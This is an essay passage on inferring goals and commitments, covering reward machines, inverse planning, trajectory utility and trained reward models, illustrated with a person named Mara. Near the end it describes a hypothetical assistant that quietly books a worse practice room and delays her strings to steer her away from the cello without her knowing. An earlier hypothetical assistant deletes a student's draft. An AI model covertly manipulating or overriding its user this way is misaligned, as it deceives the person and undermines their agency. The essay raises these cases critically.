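An agent that wants the blue gem but has a limited search will often stop planning before it discovers that it needs more keys, so the space behind the first door looks promising because it is close to the gem. An observer who allows for this gives blue a probability of 93 per cent. One who expects nearly perfect planning gives blue only 31 per cent and thinks yellow is twice as likely as blue, because a good planner who wanted the blue gem would not have wasted the key. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues stress that a system meant to help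 people should not treat a person's failure to reach a goal as evidence that the person never wanted it.

They identify the agent's partial plans with intentions in Bratman's sense, but their agent reconsiders more readily than Bratman's planner, since any situation the plan doesn't cover sets off a new search. The tutor's arrival and the planted drift in the restaurant game would both do this. Whether Mara persists then depends on her goal. If she wants to learn the cello, a new search leads her back to it, but if she just wants to learn something, it may lead her to the tutor. Because the goal itself never changes, the model assumes that people stick to their goals and doesn't explain why they do.

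It also requires the observer to list the possible goals in advance. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024) relaxes this requirement by using the agent's actions to suggest new goals. For example, in a game about spelling words with blocks, an "i" stacked on an "n" suggests the word "pink". A planning model then tests how well that goal explains the agent's moves.

### Formulas and reward machines

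We can also put the structure into the goal. Linear temporal logic adds the operators "next", "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic. A promise to help might become

always (promised → eventually (helped or released))

This formula is true or false of any trajectory, so it amounts to an indicator utility, but it fits on one line however many histories it covers. Subramani and colleagues show that, because a formula has only two values, it can't strictly rank three deterministic policies in an environment without chance. So no formula could rank helping a friend move above phoning to cancel, and phoning above saying nothing.

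Reward machines represent tasks using numerical rewards. In *Reward Machines*, Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020) define one by a finite set of memory states, a starting state, a rule for moving between states when certain events occur, and a rule for the reward in each state. In their main example, a robot has to bring coffee to an office without stepping on any decorations. The machine starts in a "no coffee" state and moves to a "has coffee" state when the robot picks up a cup. Reaching the office with coffee earns a reward of 1, reaching it without coffee earns nothing, and stepping on a decoration ends the task.

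The reward for entering the office isn't Markovian if the state records only the robot's position, but it is if the state also includes the machine's memory, so standard learning algorithms still work. A machine with one memory state gives an ordinary Markovian reward. No reward machine can count without limit, so none could check, for periods of any length, whether Mara had spent more evenings on the cello than on Portuguese.

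*Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) describes temporal logic as declarative, because a formula specifies what should happen, and reward machines as procedural, because they specify how to reward it along the way. Formulas in the "regular" class translate into reward machines, as *Skill Machines* (2022) explains, but others don't. Suppose a borrower has promised to repay a debt eventually and has a one-in-a-million chance of doing so each month. Over an endless future he is certain to repay, so the formula "eventually repaid" ranks him as high as someone who pays tomorrow. A reward machine with discounting ranks him barely above someone who never pays, which is closer to most lenders' view.

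### Mara's machine

The switching cost from Mara's four evenings takes three memory states.

| Memory state | If she plays the cello | If she studies Portuguese |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing begun | 3; move to "cello under way" | 3, or 4 with the tutor; move to "Portuguese under way" |
| Cello under way | 3; no move | 3 − 5, or 4 − 5 with the tutor; move to "Portuguese under way" |
| Portuguese under way | 3 − 5; move to "cello under way" | 3, or 4 with the tutor; no move |

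For the week CCPP, the machine gives 3, 3, −1 and 4, which again total 9. If we plan backwards from the last evening, she still does best to stay with the cello when the tutor arrives.

The same machine works for a month of thirty evenings. A planner has to consider at most 180 situations, one for each combination of evening, memory state and whether there is a tutor. A table that scored every history separately would need over a billion entries, even without recording whether there was a tutor. The machine needs only four numbers (3, 3, 4 and 5) and its rules for moving between memory states.

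The machine still gives the wrong result if Mara planned to alternate between the two subjects. To fix this, we could add the states "alternating, cello next" and "alternating, Portuguese next". But the machine would then need to detect when she adopts that plan, which nobody can see by watching what she practises. Toro Icarte and colleagues assume that the agent can detect all the relevant events, which is reasonable for an event like getting a cup of coffee but less so for a decision.

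### Learning a machine from behaviour

An observer can sometimes infer an agent's reward machine from its actions. The central idea of *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2025) is that if an agent would act differently in the same situation after two different histories, those histories must have led to different memory states. The paper's algorithm collects such pairs of histories and looks for the smallest machine that puts the two histories in each pair into different states.

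Shehab and colleagues prove that this succeeds if the observer knows the agent's choice probabilities after all histories of a certain length, although it can't distinguish between machines that produce the same behaviour. With S situations and at most u memory states, S × u² steps are always enough. For a robot patrolling four rooms on a 16-square grid, that is 256 steps, though six were enough in practice. This is encouraging, because no finite set of histories would identify an arbitrary utility function over an endless future. But the observer needs probabilities for histories that the agent may never have lived through, and Shehab and colleagues leave learning from a limited number of demonstrations for later work. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2026) extends the method to cases where the observer also doesn't know which events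 matter.

In one of the 2025 examples, a robot has to stack blocks in one arrangement and then another, without passing through a forbidden arrangement. Once it has succeeded or failed, nothing it does makes any further difference, so it moves at random in both cases. With four memory states allowed, more than 1,000 machines fitted its behaviour. Similarly, someone who has kept a promise and someone who has broken one may spend the next day in exactly the same way. If they do, we can't learn from their later behaviour that the two histories differ in value.

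### Goals as programs

Some projects are awkward to write as a reward machine but easy to write as a program. Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2024), in *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs*, mention a man who set out to park in every space in a supermarket car park. For a car park with only 20 spaces, a reward machine would need over a million memory states, one for each set of spaces he might have used so far, while a program can keep a list of the spaces he has used.

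Davidson and colleagues asked people to invent games in a virtual bedroom full of toys, and translated 98 of these games into programs. Each program uses terms such as "once", "then" and "until" to specify what the player should do, and also specifies how to score the game. An interpreter turns the program into a state machine, runs it on a record of a player's states and actions, and returns the score. People often used the same structures in their games. The five most common structures made up almost half of all occurrences, and half of the 126 different structures appeared only once. These regularities could give a learner a reasonable prior over goals, and Davidson and colleagues suggest using their programs this way.

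Roboticists now use language models to write reward programs from a description of the task. *InterEvolve* (2026) divides a humanoid robot's task into stages, each of which can last until a condition holds, run out of time or send the robot back to an earlier stage. Those rules resemble the conditions under which a person keeps, drops or resumes a plan. However, *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026) warns that a precise program can still reward the wrong thing if the available variables leave out something important. A program for promises would have this problem if no variable recorded whether someone had been released from a promise. And Davidson and colleagues admit that it isn't obvious how to write a goal like doing well in school as a program.

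### A utility function needs a planner

Mara's machine is a trajectory utility, since it assigns a number to every possible week. A temporal logic formula and a program that scores a game are trajectory utilities too. Defenders of trajectory utility are therefore right that sticking to what one has begun doesn't require a different kind of mathematical object. The machine is also a better example for them than the indicator utility, because it is small, a computer can maximize it, and Mara's behaviour could refute it. But it has these advantages because somebody gave it a memory for what she has under way, which is much of what the critics were asking for. Both sides could therefore accept a trajectory utility with explicit structure.

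Options and limited search add information about how an agent plans that isn't in its utility function. The agent in the maze has a utility of 1 for holding the blue gem and 0 otherwise, and it fails because of how it plans. A second agent with the same utility and a larger search budget would collect the other keys first and get the gem, so we can't predict from utility alone which agent will succeed.

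A defender of trajectory utility could assign a utility of 1 to the exact path the first agent took. The agent would then have wanted to end up behind a door with no key, and it would have succeeded. An observer who believed this would leave the agent there, but one who inferred that it wanted the gem would give it another key.

The defender could also include the effort of thinking in the utility function, as we did for the economizer. An ideal maximizer would then decide how long to think by weighing the benefits against the effort. But working out how long to think can be harder than the original problem, and the agent in the maze can't know what a longer search would reveal until it has searched. To predict what the agent does, the defender still has to describe how a limited agent makes decisions.

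Mara's machine doesn't include such a description, so its 5 could represent either the finisher's wish to see the cello through or the trouble the economizer expects from changing her plans. The machine would therefore make the same prediction for both women even if a friend removed that trouble.

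## Do models with plans and goals predict new behaviour better?

Reward machines, search budgets and inferred programs all take effort to design and compute with. For predicting behaviour, that effort is worthwhile only if the forecasts improve. Researchers can check this by fitting a model to what people do in some situations, then comparing its predictions for other situations with those of a flat model fitted to the same data.

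The answer may depend on what is new. Suppose we have watched Ines walk to the library every Monday.

- New goal: on Tuesday she wants bread, and we have to work out from her first few turns that she is heading for the bakery.
- New environment: she moves to another town and wants to find the library there.
- New obstacle: she is halfway to her usual library when she finds the road closed.

A model that only copies Ines's turns is useless in the new town. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) illustrates the problem with a copied policy that acts at random wherever the demonstrator has never been. In a changed environment, its behaviour can be meaningless even from the same starting point. A flat reward model can instead infer that Ines gets a reward for reaching a library and plan a new route, just as a model that attributes a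 goal to her would.

These two models make different predictions when the closed road leaves her nearer to the bakery and she would have been equally happy to go there. The reward model predicts that she will go to the bakery, while a model with commitments gives some probability to her finding another way to the library. So predicting better than a model that copies actions is not evidence that people have commitments.

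A prediction also needs the right level of confidence. One common way to score a model is to take the geometric mean of the probabilities it gave to what people actually did, which penalises confident mistakes heavily. In the restaurant game, 70 per cent of the original players persisted, compared with 56 per cent of the later solo players. Four simple forecasts would have scored as follows.

| Forecast chance of persisting | Score on the original players | Score on the later players |
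|---|---|---|
| 5% (close to the reward model) | 12% | 18% |
| 95% (commitment almost certain) | 39% | 26% |
| 70% (the original players' rate) | 54% | 48% |
| 50% (a coin toss) | 50% | 50% |

Anyone who expected commitment would have predicted the players' behaviour much better than the reward model did, but worse than a coin toss if they were too confident. Even predictions based on the commitment rate among the original players were worse than a coin toss when the game was repeated.

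### Judging what other people are doing

Shah, Saeed and colleagues (2026), in *A computational framework for understanding embodied plans*, tested a model called GenEA that represents an agent's body as well as its goal. GenEA searches for movements that would achieve the goal, simulates gravity, and gives more probability to plans that take less energy. In one experiment, 60 people saw pictures of a hand picking up blocks and rated which of two finished arrangements the builder wanted. On other trials, they saw the start and the finish and rated which of two first moves the builder had made. Across trials, GenEA's answers correlated with theirs at .88. In two further experiments, the correlation was .93 for people's judgements of whether the builder had used one hand or two, and .91 for their judgements of how hard it would be to cross a row of platforms.

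GenEA matched people's judgements significantly better than the alternatives did. These included simple rules, such as choosing the arrangement that required moving the blocks the shortest distance; the language model GPT-5, which OpenAI has since replaced with stronger models; and a version of GenEA without the simulated physics. People judged light wooden platforms harder to cross than heavy stone ones of the same shape. GenEA predicted this difference, but the version without physics treated the platforms alike. Because that version also plans, GenEA's advantage over it shows the value of simulating physics rather than of planning. GenEA's advantage over the simple rules is better evidence for planning, though none of the alternatives was a flat reward model fitted to the same judgements.

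The experiments also measured what observers think, and no participant had to build anything. If observers of the restaurant game had all expected players to turn round after the drift, a model that agreed with them perfectly would have been wrong about 35 of the 50 players. Aalap Shah and colleagues suggest only that GenEA could "in principle" explain how people would build the structures. People answered more slowly when the two options were closer according to GenEA, which suggests that they were thinking in a similar way. But in the experiment about hands, the version without physics accounted for response times just as well.

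### Learning a task from three examples

Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling (2025), in *Rational Inverse Reasoning*, tested whether a machine could watch someone do a task once or three times and then do it with different objects in a different layout. In their method, a model that handles images and text proposes programs describing what the demonstrator was trying to do, and a planner scores how well each program explains the demonstrations. In the comparison method, the same kind of model proposes and revises programs without the planner's scores.

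| Test | Success with planner scores | Success without them |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated spatial tasks, one demonstration | 30% | 19% |
| Simulated spatial tasks, three demonstrations | 59% | 22% |
| Simulated tasks that also need counting or conditions, three demonstrations | 24% | 14% |
| Real robot arm, three demonstrations | 57% | 10% |

On the simulated spatial tasks, two extra demonstrations nearly doubled the success rate with the planner but barely changed it without the planner. The planner can identify actions that need explaining. If someone carries a mug past the sink on the way to a shelf, a shorter route must have been available for this to suggest that they wanted to visit the sink. The planner searches for a shorter route, and further demonstrations in other layouts make it less likely that the person passed the sink by coincidence.

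The robot results come from only four tasks. The method identified the intended task in three of them, while the comparison method identified it in none, so the comparison method's 10 per cent success rate was due to luck. That figure also exaggerates the gap, because a variant of the comparison method that received less information about the scene did better. Zandonati and colleagues report an overall advantage of 28 percentage points with three demonstrations, which suggests that the best competing method succeeded about 29 per cent of the time.

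This is good evidence that planning helps a machine carry a goal over to a new environment. It is weaker evidence against flat models, because both methods wrote programs that contained goals. The robot also had to complete the task, which isn't the same as predicting how the demonstrator would have completed it. Since the demonstrators were carrying out set tasks, the experiment didn't test whether they would stick with a goal after something better came along.

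### Predicting people's next moves

Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, tried to predict the behaviour of real people. Ten participants acted out ten routines on a grid, such as patrolling its edge or moving all the pink blocks to a corner. A method called ROTE took the start of each performance, used a language model to generate short programs that could have produced it, and gave more weight to the programs that fitted best.

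ROTE was right 33 per cent of the time when predicting several moves ahead. A language model that predicted the moves directly was right 18 per cent of the time, and AutoToM, an inverse planner that infers beliefs and goals, was right 16 per cent of the time. Those two methods did about as well as random guessing among the six possible actions, which would have been right about 17 per cent of the time. All three methods used fairly small language models, with 8 to 16 billion parameters, and larger ones might change the ranking.

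ROTE's programs have a memory, so they can represent "go up until you reach a wall, then go down", but they don't have to represent anything the person wants. ROTE's success is therefore stronger evidence that structure helps prediction than that goals do. In a separate study, 25 people tried to predict the same kind of behaviour and were about as accurate as ROTE at predicting the next move. ROTE did better on some repetitive routines, but people did much better on tasks with a goal, such as collecting the pink blocks. People were also better at predicting the clockwise patrol, so goals don't explain the whole difference.

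Jha and colleagues also tested ROTE in new environments. Given 20 of an agent's moves, ROTE used the programs it had already found to predict the agent's next ten moves in a different layout. It was less accurate than in the original layout but more accurate than every other method tested, including a neural network trained to copy actions. But the researchers had written the agents as computer programs, which favoured a method that looks for programs. The experiment doesn't show that people's routines would carry over to new environments equally well.

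### Wikipedia games and taxi drivers

An older study, by Cundy and Filan (2018), came closer to a fair comparison between a flat model and a structured one. It used records of Wikispeedia, a game in which players try to get from one Wikipedia article to another in as few clicks as possible. The flat model subtracted 1 for each click and added 20 for reaching the target. The structured model used the same rewards, but its players also knew how to reach certain common pages, such as "United States" or "Europe", and could choose one of these skills instead of a single link. It fitted best with about 150 skills.

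The researchers fitted the models to half of the games and tested them on the rest. Given a player's first few clicks, each model had to choose between the real target and a random page that was equally far away. The flat model was right 62 per cent of the time and the structured one 66 per cent, where chance is 50 per cent. The structured model therefore had a real but small advantage in recognizing new goals. A simple measure of how similar the pages' words were did about as well as the structured model, and earlier researchers' hand-crafted features did better, though neither method represents a plan. Knowing what the pages are about apparently helps more in guessing where a player is going than knowing that players use skills.

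Cundy and Filan also left out games in which players used the "back" button, because the effect of going back depends on earlier clicks and so would have broken the Markov property. Players most visibly gave up on a route in these games, so the result provides little evidence about when people persist.

The difference was much larger for their simulated taxi driver. After five journeys, the structured learner assigned the true reward function a probability of 0.55, even without knowing the driver's skills in advance, while the flat learner assigned it less than 0.03. But the researchers had built the driver to choose among skills, so a learner that assumed this was almost bound to do better.

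### When the assumed planner is wrong

The taxi experiment is more useful as a warning that more data doesn't correct a learner that mistakes habits for preferences. In a version where the structured learner was given the driver's skills, the flat learner gave the true reward a lower probability as it saw more journeys, because it kept changing its estimate of the rewards to explain the driver's habitual detours.

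A model that includes plans can make the same mistake if people don't plan the way it assumes. The 2019 experiments by Rohin Shah and colleagues show how harmful this can be. As before, scores are shares of the maximum reward.

| What the learner assumed | Agent that planned perfectly | Agent that planned well but acted noisily |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect planning | 87.3% | 8.5% |
| Noisy choices | 73.9% | 90.7% |

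Wrongly assuming that the agent was perfect did much more harm than wrongly assuming it was noisy, which only wasted some information. A learner that assumed perfection had to treat every slip as something the agent wanted. Replacing the learner's neural network with an exact planner didn't help. The learner then recovered only 8.7 per cent of the reward for a noisy agent, compared with 98.1 per cent for a perfect one.

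Shah and colleagues also describe a student who starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline because he underestimated the work. A learner that assumed he cared too much about immediate rewards might conclude that he enjoyed the long nights of writing, and an assistant that believed this might delete his draft so that he could enjoy writing it again.

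Wrongly assuming that someone has a commitment could do similar harm. Suppose Mara plays the cello every evening out of habit, but we think she is following a plan to master it. If the music room is locked, we would expect her to look for another room, but she goes home and watches television. An assistant that made the same mistake might book her a room across town to help with a project she doesn't have.

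One of the networks in these experiments predicted moves well without identifying the agents' goals. The reverse happened with the exact planner, which recovered nearly all of the reward for perfect agents but predicted only 25.7 per cent of their moves on grids with new walls. This is partly because several moves were often equally good, so a learner could identify an agent's goals without being able to predict which move the agent would pick.

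### Predicting people without explicit plans

Neural networks trained on large records of human choices are harder to beat than most of the flat models above. The best known is Centaur, which Marcel Binz and colleagues made by training a 70-billion-parameter language model on Psych-101, a dataset of 10.7 million choices by more than 60,000 people in 160 experiments. Centaur has no component designed for plans or goals, but *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition* (2026) reports that it matched human behaviour better than existing cognitive models, including on some tasks that weren't in its training data.

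To see how far this success extends, Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, trained fourteen smaller models on the same data and tested them on new people in familiar experiments and on 18 new experiments. The results for their eight main models, converted to the geometric-mean score used for the restaurant game, are below.

| Test | Eight trained models | Best model without this training |
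|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 58–60% | 52% |
| New experiments | 36–45% | 42% |

All fourteen trained models beat the best untrained one on familiar experiments, but only three did so on new ones. Training on human choices therefore helped a great deal with new people but much less reliably with new kinds of task. The two results aren't directly comparable, though, because some experiments are harder to predict than others.

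No one has published cognitive models' scores on the new experiments, so we can't tell whether models with plans would have done better. Contrary to critics' suspicions, the networks weren't just continuing patterns in people's earlier choices. When Oh and Gobet hid the content of what participants saw and the feedback they received, the networks lost about three-quarters of what they had learned and did worse than chance.

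Networks can also help researchers find what planning models miss. Oh and Gobet describe an earlier study of the game 4-in-a-row, in which researchers trained networks on 82.8 million moves by 1.2 million players. By comparing the networks' predictions with those of a model that searches ahead, the researchers found systematic errors in the search model that they couldn't have seen in the raw data. These errors are evidence against that particular account of planning, and they help show how to improve it. Explicit structure also need not make a model less accurate. In another study Oh and Gobet cite, a language model wrote explicit cognitive models as computer code, and these matched or beat Centaur.

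Predicting someone's next choice is also easier than predicting a long series of them. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) compared Centaur's predictions with the behaviour it generates on its own. In one task, people explore more when they have six choices left than when they have one, since they will have time to use what they learn. Given a real person's choices so far, Centaur predicted the next one about as well as a specialized model. But when it made all the choices itself, it did not explore more when it had more choices left. In another task, where the correct rule changes from time to time, it kept using old rules after the change and dropped rules that were still correct, both much more often than people do.

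Those errors concern when to persist and when to change course, so they matter for predicting commitments. Someone forecasting Mara's month has to predict all thirty evenings in advance. A model that was right on 90 per cent of evenings, with independent errors, would get all thirty right only about 4 per cent of the time.

A defender of trajectory utility could still point to Centaur. Since Centaur is a policy, some trajectory utility ranks its most likely choices first, and that utility would also make predictions about new people. But the predictions come from Centaur's training, and we could write the utility down only after the network had made them. The network may also have learned about plans from the human writing it was trained on, in which people often explain what they intend to do. Pirolli (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, objects that Centaur leads towards a "unified model of behavior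 sans cognition". That is a fair objection to Centaur as an explanation of why people act, but it doesn't count against Centaur's predictions.

### Too many possible plans

A learner that reasons about plans also has to decide which plans to consider. Cundy and Filan allowed their taxi driver only a few skills, but these give 697 possible sets. If a Wikispeedia player might have any combination of 150 skills, there are more than 10⁴⁵ sets. Cundy and Filan concluded that their method could not handle a problem of that size, and in the Wikipedia test they chose the skills from the most frequently visited pages.

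Newer methods use language models to suggest a few plausible candidates, but checking them can still be slow. An ordinary robot needs only one movement that works, but the planner in *Rational Inverse Reasoning* needs many possible movements for each plan, so it calculates large batches of them in parallel. Jha and colleagues note that inverse planners built on language models often generate thousands of words or word fragments for each prediction. ROTE is slow to find its programs but can then run them very quickly for as many steps as necessary. With all these methods, the candidates may not include the right plan. A flat network avoids that risk but needs far more data to begin with.

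### The missing test of persistence

So far, models with plans and goals have shown a small advantage in recognizing new goals and a larger one in carrying out a known kind of task in a new environment. An advantage for new obstacles and better offers is expected but has not been shown. None of these comparisons tested whether a person will stick with a goal when something else becomes more attractive, the situation that made Mara's behaviour interesting.

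The restaurant game could provide such a test. Researchers could fit two models to how players respond to planted drifts: one with a penalty for changing restaurants and one with an intention that grows stronger over time. Both should be able to reproduce the average rate of persistence. Researchers could then use each model to predict how often new players will take a path that closes off a restaurant, which a switching penalty alone doesn't explain. The intention model could predict that players will choose this path more often as their intention strengthens, provided it also specifies that people protect their intentions in this way. Researchers should also fit a large neural network to the same players' data, since it might predict both results without a built-in concept of intention.

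## Do trained reward models that score whole transcripts escape the objection?

Developers of language models already use something very like a utility function over trajectories. Their reward models are neural networks that take a user's request and a complete answer, or the full record of an agent's work, and return a single number. The text so far is the state, each new word is an action, and the transcript is the trajectory. Developers train a language model to produce transcripts that score highly. If this works, defenders of trajectory utility can tell their critics that people already learn such functions from data and put them to good use.

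Training a language model with one score for each whole answer does work. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a small language model on 5,000 prompts each. One copy was trained on maths problems, and a program checked its final answers. Another was trained on ordinary chat requests, and a reward model that was never given a correct solution assigned one score at the end of each answer.

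| Training | Maths problems solved (MATH500) | Wins against an older GPT-4 (Arena-Hard) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | 26.5% |
| Maths problems, program checks the answer | 79.8% | 64.2% |
| Chat requests, reward model scores the answer | 79.2% | 79.4% |

The copy trained on chat requests became almost as good at maths as the one trained on maths, though the checker still helped more on the hardest competition problems. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think reward learning is suitable only for narrow tasks and contexts in which people are willing to weigh their values on a single scale. The copy's progress suggests that the tasks needn't be very narrow, but a maths test can't show whether people's values fit on one scale.

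### Fitting a score to comparisons

Suppose Mara asks an assistant to arrange her week. Answer A keeps her evenings for the cello and answer B gives them to the tutor. An annotator reads both and says which is better. Developers usually assume that annotators follow the Bradley–Terry model, which Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, write with a noise parameter. With that parameter set to 1, the model is

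P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x, A) − r(x, B)]))

where x is the request and r is the score. This is the Boltzmann model for a choice between two options. If A scores 1.5 and B scores 0.5, the annotator should choose A 73 per cent of the time.

Training adjusts the network to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible. If the annotator chose A, the adjustment widens the gap between the two scores in proportion to the 27 per cent the network had given B. If she chose B, the adjustment narrows the gap and is nearly three times as strong, because the network had given A 73 per cent. Only score differences between answers to the same request matter, so adding 100 to every score would not change the result.

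### Assumptions from pretraining

If r could be any function at all, we could infer nothing about other answers from the annotator's choice, just as we could infer nothing about histories that hadn't occurred from Mara's past evenings. But a reward model starts as a language model that has already learned, from an enormous amount of text, which passages resemble each other. A comparison about Mara's cello can therefore change the scores of answers about someone else's marathon training.

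*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this starting point matters. It describes two reward models from the same developer, trained on the same comparisons but built on different language models, Llama and Gemma. For the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", the Llama-based model scored versions of "Freedom" highest, and the Gemma-based model scored versions of "Love" highest.

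Christian and colleagues then trained their own pairs of reward models. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two families narrowed early in training, but the narrowing stopped about a third of the way through. Reducing the gap further seemed to take 100,000 comparisons or more, and reward models built on a third family, Qwen, still differed from the others after that many.

Trained reward models escape the charge of emptiness because they make definite predictions about transcripts that no annotator has seen. But some of those predictions come from assumptions that neither the annotators nor the defender of trajectory utility chose.

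### Unfamiliar requests and long records

The assumptions carry over to new material reasonably well, but not perfectly. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes a reward model that picked the better answer 72.3 per cent of the time on familiar material. Its accuracy fell to 70.29 per cent when researchers translated the prompts and to 65.69 per cent when they replaced some words in the answers at random. Other models handle new material better. *OpenReward* (2025) presents one that learned from only 27,000 examples and beat strong rivals on kinds of material it hadn't been trained on, partly because it can look up outside evidence.

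Commitments require a more specific judgement, because the same answer may suit one user and not another. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tests whether reward models can make this kind of judgement. Each task has four answers in different styles and four versions of the request, and each version suits only one answer. For example, a terse legal definition of armed robbery suits someone who asks for a precise definition, while a chatty explanation suits someone preparing a safety workshop for teenagers. Among 24 reward models, the best score was 69.97 per cent for choosing between two answers, where guessing would give 50 per cent, and 49.27 per cent for choosing among four, where guessing would give 25 per cent.

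Irrelevant changes can also affect the scores. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) reports that models judging robots can give contradictory scores to the same trajectory when someone rewords the instruction. Four general-purpose models ranked pairs of robot trajectories correctly only 61 to 65 per cent of the time.

Long records are even harder to judge. In *Aligning Agents via Planning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) built 1,171 pairs of agent records. In each pair, two agents attempt the same task with the same tools, and one does better. The best judge picked the better record 69.96 per cent of the time. Accuracy was fairly stable below 4,000 tokens (words or word fragments) but dropped sharply above 32,000, where several models did worse than chance. The test predates the current generation of models, which may well do better.

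One error that Wang and colleagues describe bears directly on commitments. When a user changed a request partway through, weak judges often preferred the agent that completed the original plan. The plan was the user's and she had given it up, so completing it did not show respect for a commitment, though it may look that way.

### Heavy optimization

A fairly accurate reward model can still mislead a system that optimizes hard against it. Suppose the system writes thousands of answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Some scores are mistakenly high, and the more answers the system writes, the more likely the winner is to have one of them. Aouad and colleagues review earlier experiments in which the true quality of the answers first rose with more optimization and then leveled off or fell.

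More comparisons help, but slowly. Aouad and colleagues find that the achievable improvement grows roughly in proportion to

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K measures how far the optimized system may move from the original one. Their experiments ranged from 600 to 300,000 comparisons. That is 500 times as much data, but √(log M) grows by only about 40 per cent. They used a large reward model in place of people, so the law still needs testing against human judgements.

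A learned score may be highest for transcripts that nobody wants, whereas the indicator utility always ranks the intended behaviour first. We can rely on the learned score only for transcripts fairly similar to those that people compared.

### Inferring the intent first

Amin, Dennler and Bobu (2026), in *GIFT*, tried to carry a robot's learned reward to new situations by working out what the person was trying to do. Their example is someone who shows a robot how to pack a bag for an art class by putting in a paintbrush. GIFT has three steps:

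1. A language model compares the demonstrations with ordinary movements in the same scene and writes down an intent, such as "pack art supplies".
2. In a new scene, the language model uses this intent to decide which objects play the same role as the paintbrush. Modelling clay does, but a toothbrush doesn't.
3. The original reward function scores the new trajectory as if the clay were the paintbrush.

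Amin and colleagues compared GIFT with matching objects by appearance, by the similarity of their descriptions, or by asking the language model to match them without an intent. They counted how often each method favoured the trajectory the person would prefer from a simulated pair. GIFT beat the best alternative by 20 per cent on the two harder tasks, packing a backpack and storing things in a drawer, and by 7 per cent on the two easier ones.

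The version without an intent is the most informative comparison because it used the same kind of language model and the same reward function, so GIFT's advantage over it must come from the intent. But the researchers had decided what the simulated person wanted and labelled the trajectories accordingly, so a method that looked for an intent had a definite one to find. They also note that the language model may infer an intent at the wrong level of generality. For example, putting a paintbrush in a bag also fits the narrower intent "pack painting supplies", under which the clay should stay on the table.

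GIFT is good evidence that representing someone's goal helps a reward function generalize. It doesn't test commitment, because no better option appears after the person has started packing.

### A test for commitments

No published test appears to measure whether reward models, or the people who rate answers for them, respect a user's commitments. The closest is Kelley and Riedl's *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026). They prepared 250 scenarios in which a long-term goal conflicts with what the user would rather do now. In one, the user wants to avoid injury but likes extreme workouts. One copy of a language model defended the goal while another, playing the user, argued against it for ten rounds. Each round multiplied the odds that the defender would side with the immediate preference by about 1.4.

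Kelley and Riedl tested a chat model rather than a reward model, and they always counted loyalty to the goal as correct, even though a user who objects ten times may really have given up the goal. A scoring guide in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) rewards advice to choose an option that is clearly better in the long term, so a judge that simply added up the outcomes would pass. Other benchmarks are similar only in name or setting. *OptionWorld* (2026) follows assistants over several days but tests whether they notice needs and keep track of permissions, and *NeuroState-Bench* (2026) concerns an agent's own commitments.

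A direct test could use the two answers about Mara's week. Answer A keeps the evenings for the cello and mentions the tutor, while Answer B gives the evenings to the tutor. Both offer to change the schedule. The versions of the transcript differ only in the earlier part, and in all of them Mara says she would enjoy the tutored lessons slightly more.

| Earlier in the transcript | Better answer |
|---|---|
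| Mara has played the cello for ten evenings but has mentioned no plan | B |
| She has said she is preparing a piece for a friend's wedding | A |
| She was preparing the piece, but the wedding is off and she has dropped the plan | B |

A reward model would pass only if it chose correctly in all three versions. One that always favoured persistence would fail, and so would one that always favoured the more enjoyable evening. Random guessing would pass one time in eight. Researchers could also vary how much text separates Mara's plan from her request, since reward models have so much trouble with long records.

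The answers in the table are only a starting point. Real users should have the final say about their own cases, and researchers should ask them on the day and again some weeks later. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) argues that immediate ratings miss longer-term effects, including effects on people's agency. *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Lam and colleagues, 2026) analysed the chat histories of 52 volunteers, who often expressed surprise and dissatisfaction on seeing how much they had relied on language models for personal judgements. Later ratings can mislead too, because people may defend whatever they ended up doing.

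The test should also include annotators. If people who have read about the wedding still prefer answer B, a reward model that agrees with them has learned their preferences correctly, and the problem is in the comparisons it was trained on.

### What makes the score learnable

A defender can correctly point out that GIFT as a whole, including the inferred intent, still assigns a number to every trajectory, as would any reward model that passed the commitment test. But the experiments let us separate the form of the function from the structure that produces its scores. The scores for new material changed when Amin and colleagues varied only how objects were matched, and when Christian and colleagues varied only the underlying language model.

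Whether a judge scores records or only picks the better one seems to matter less. The best judge in Wang and colleagues' test compared two records without scoring either, and it was less than one percentage point more accurate than the best model that scored each record separately. Zhou and Li found that models trained to give scores did better, so learning to score may have some advantage. Developers also need a number for the kind of training that Yin and colleagues carried out.

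The success of reward models shows that utility over whole trajectories is a convenient format. But these models generalize mostly because of structure the network contributes, and nobody has yet shown whether that structure includes commitments.

These models also score an assistant's transcripts and learn from the pooled judgements of many annotators. The defender wanted a utility function for Mara, which would have to score months of her own life, and she could not compare even a thousand pairs of those months.

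## Does an assistant that maximizes a person's trajectory utility respect their agency?

Suppose someone overcame these obstacles, and Mara's assistant knew exactly how she would score every life she might lead. Her best life with Portuguese scores 104, and her best life with the cello scores 100. The assistant, which handles her bookings, starts reserving the practice room with the noisy radiator and puts off ordering new strings. After a few frustrating months, which lower her score by 1, she gives up the cello and takes up Portuguese. She ends up with 103 and never finds out that the assistant made practising harder.

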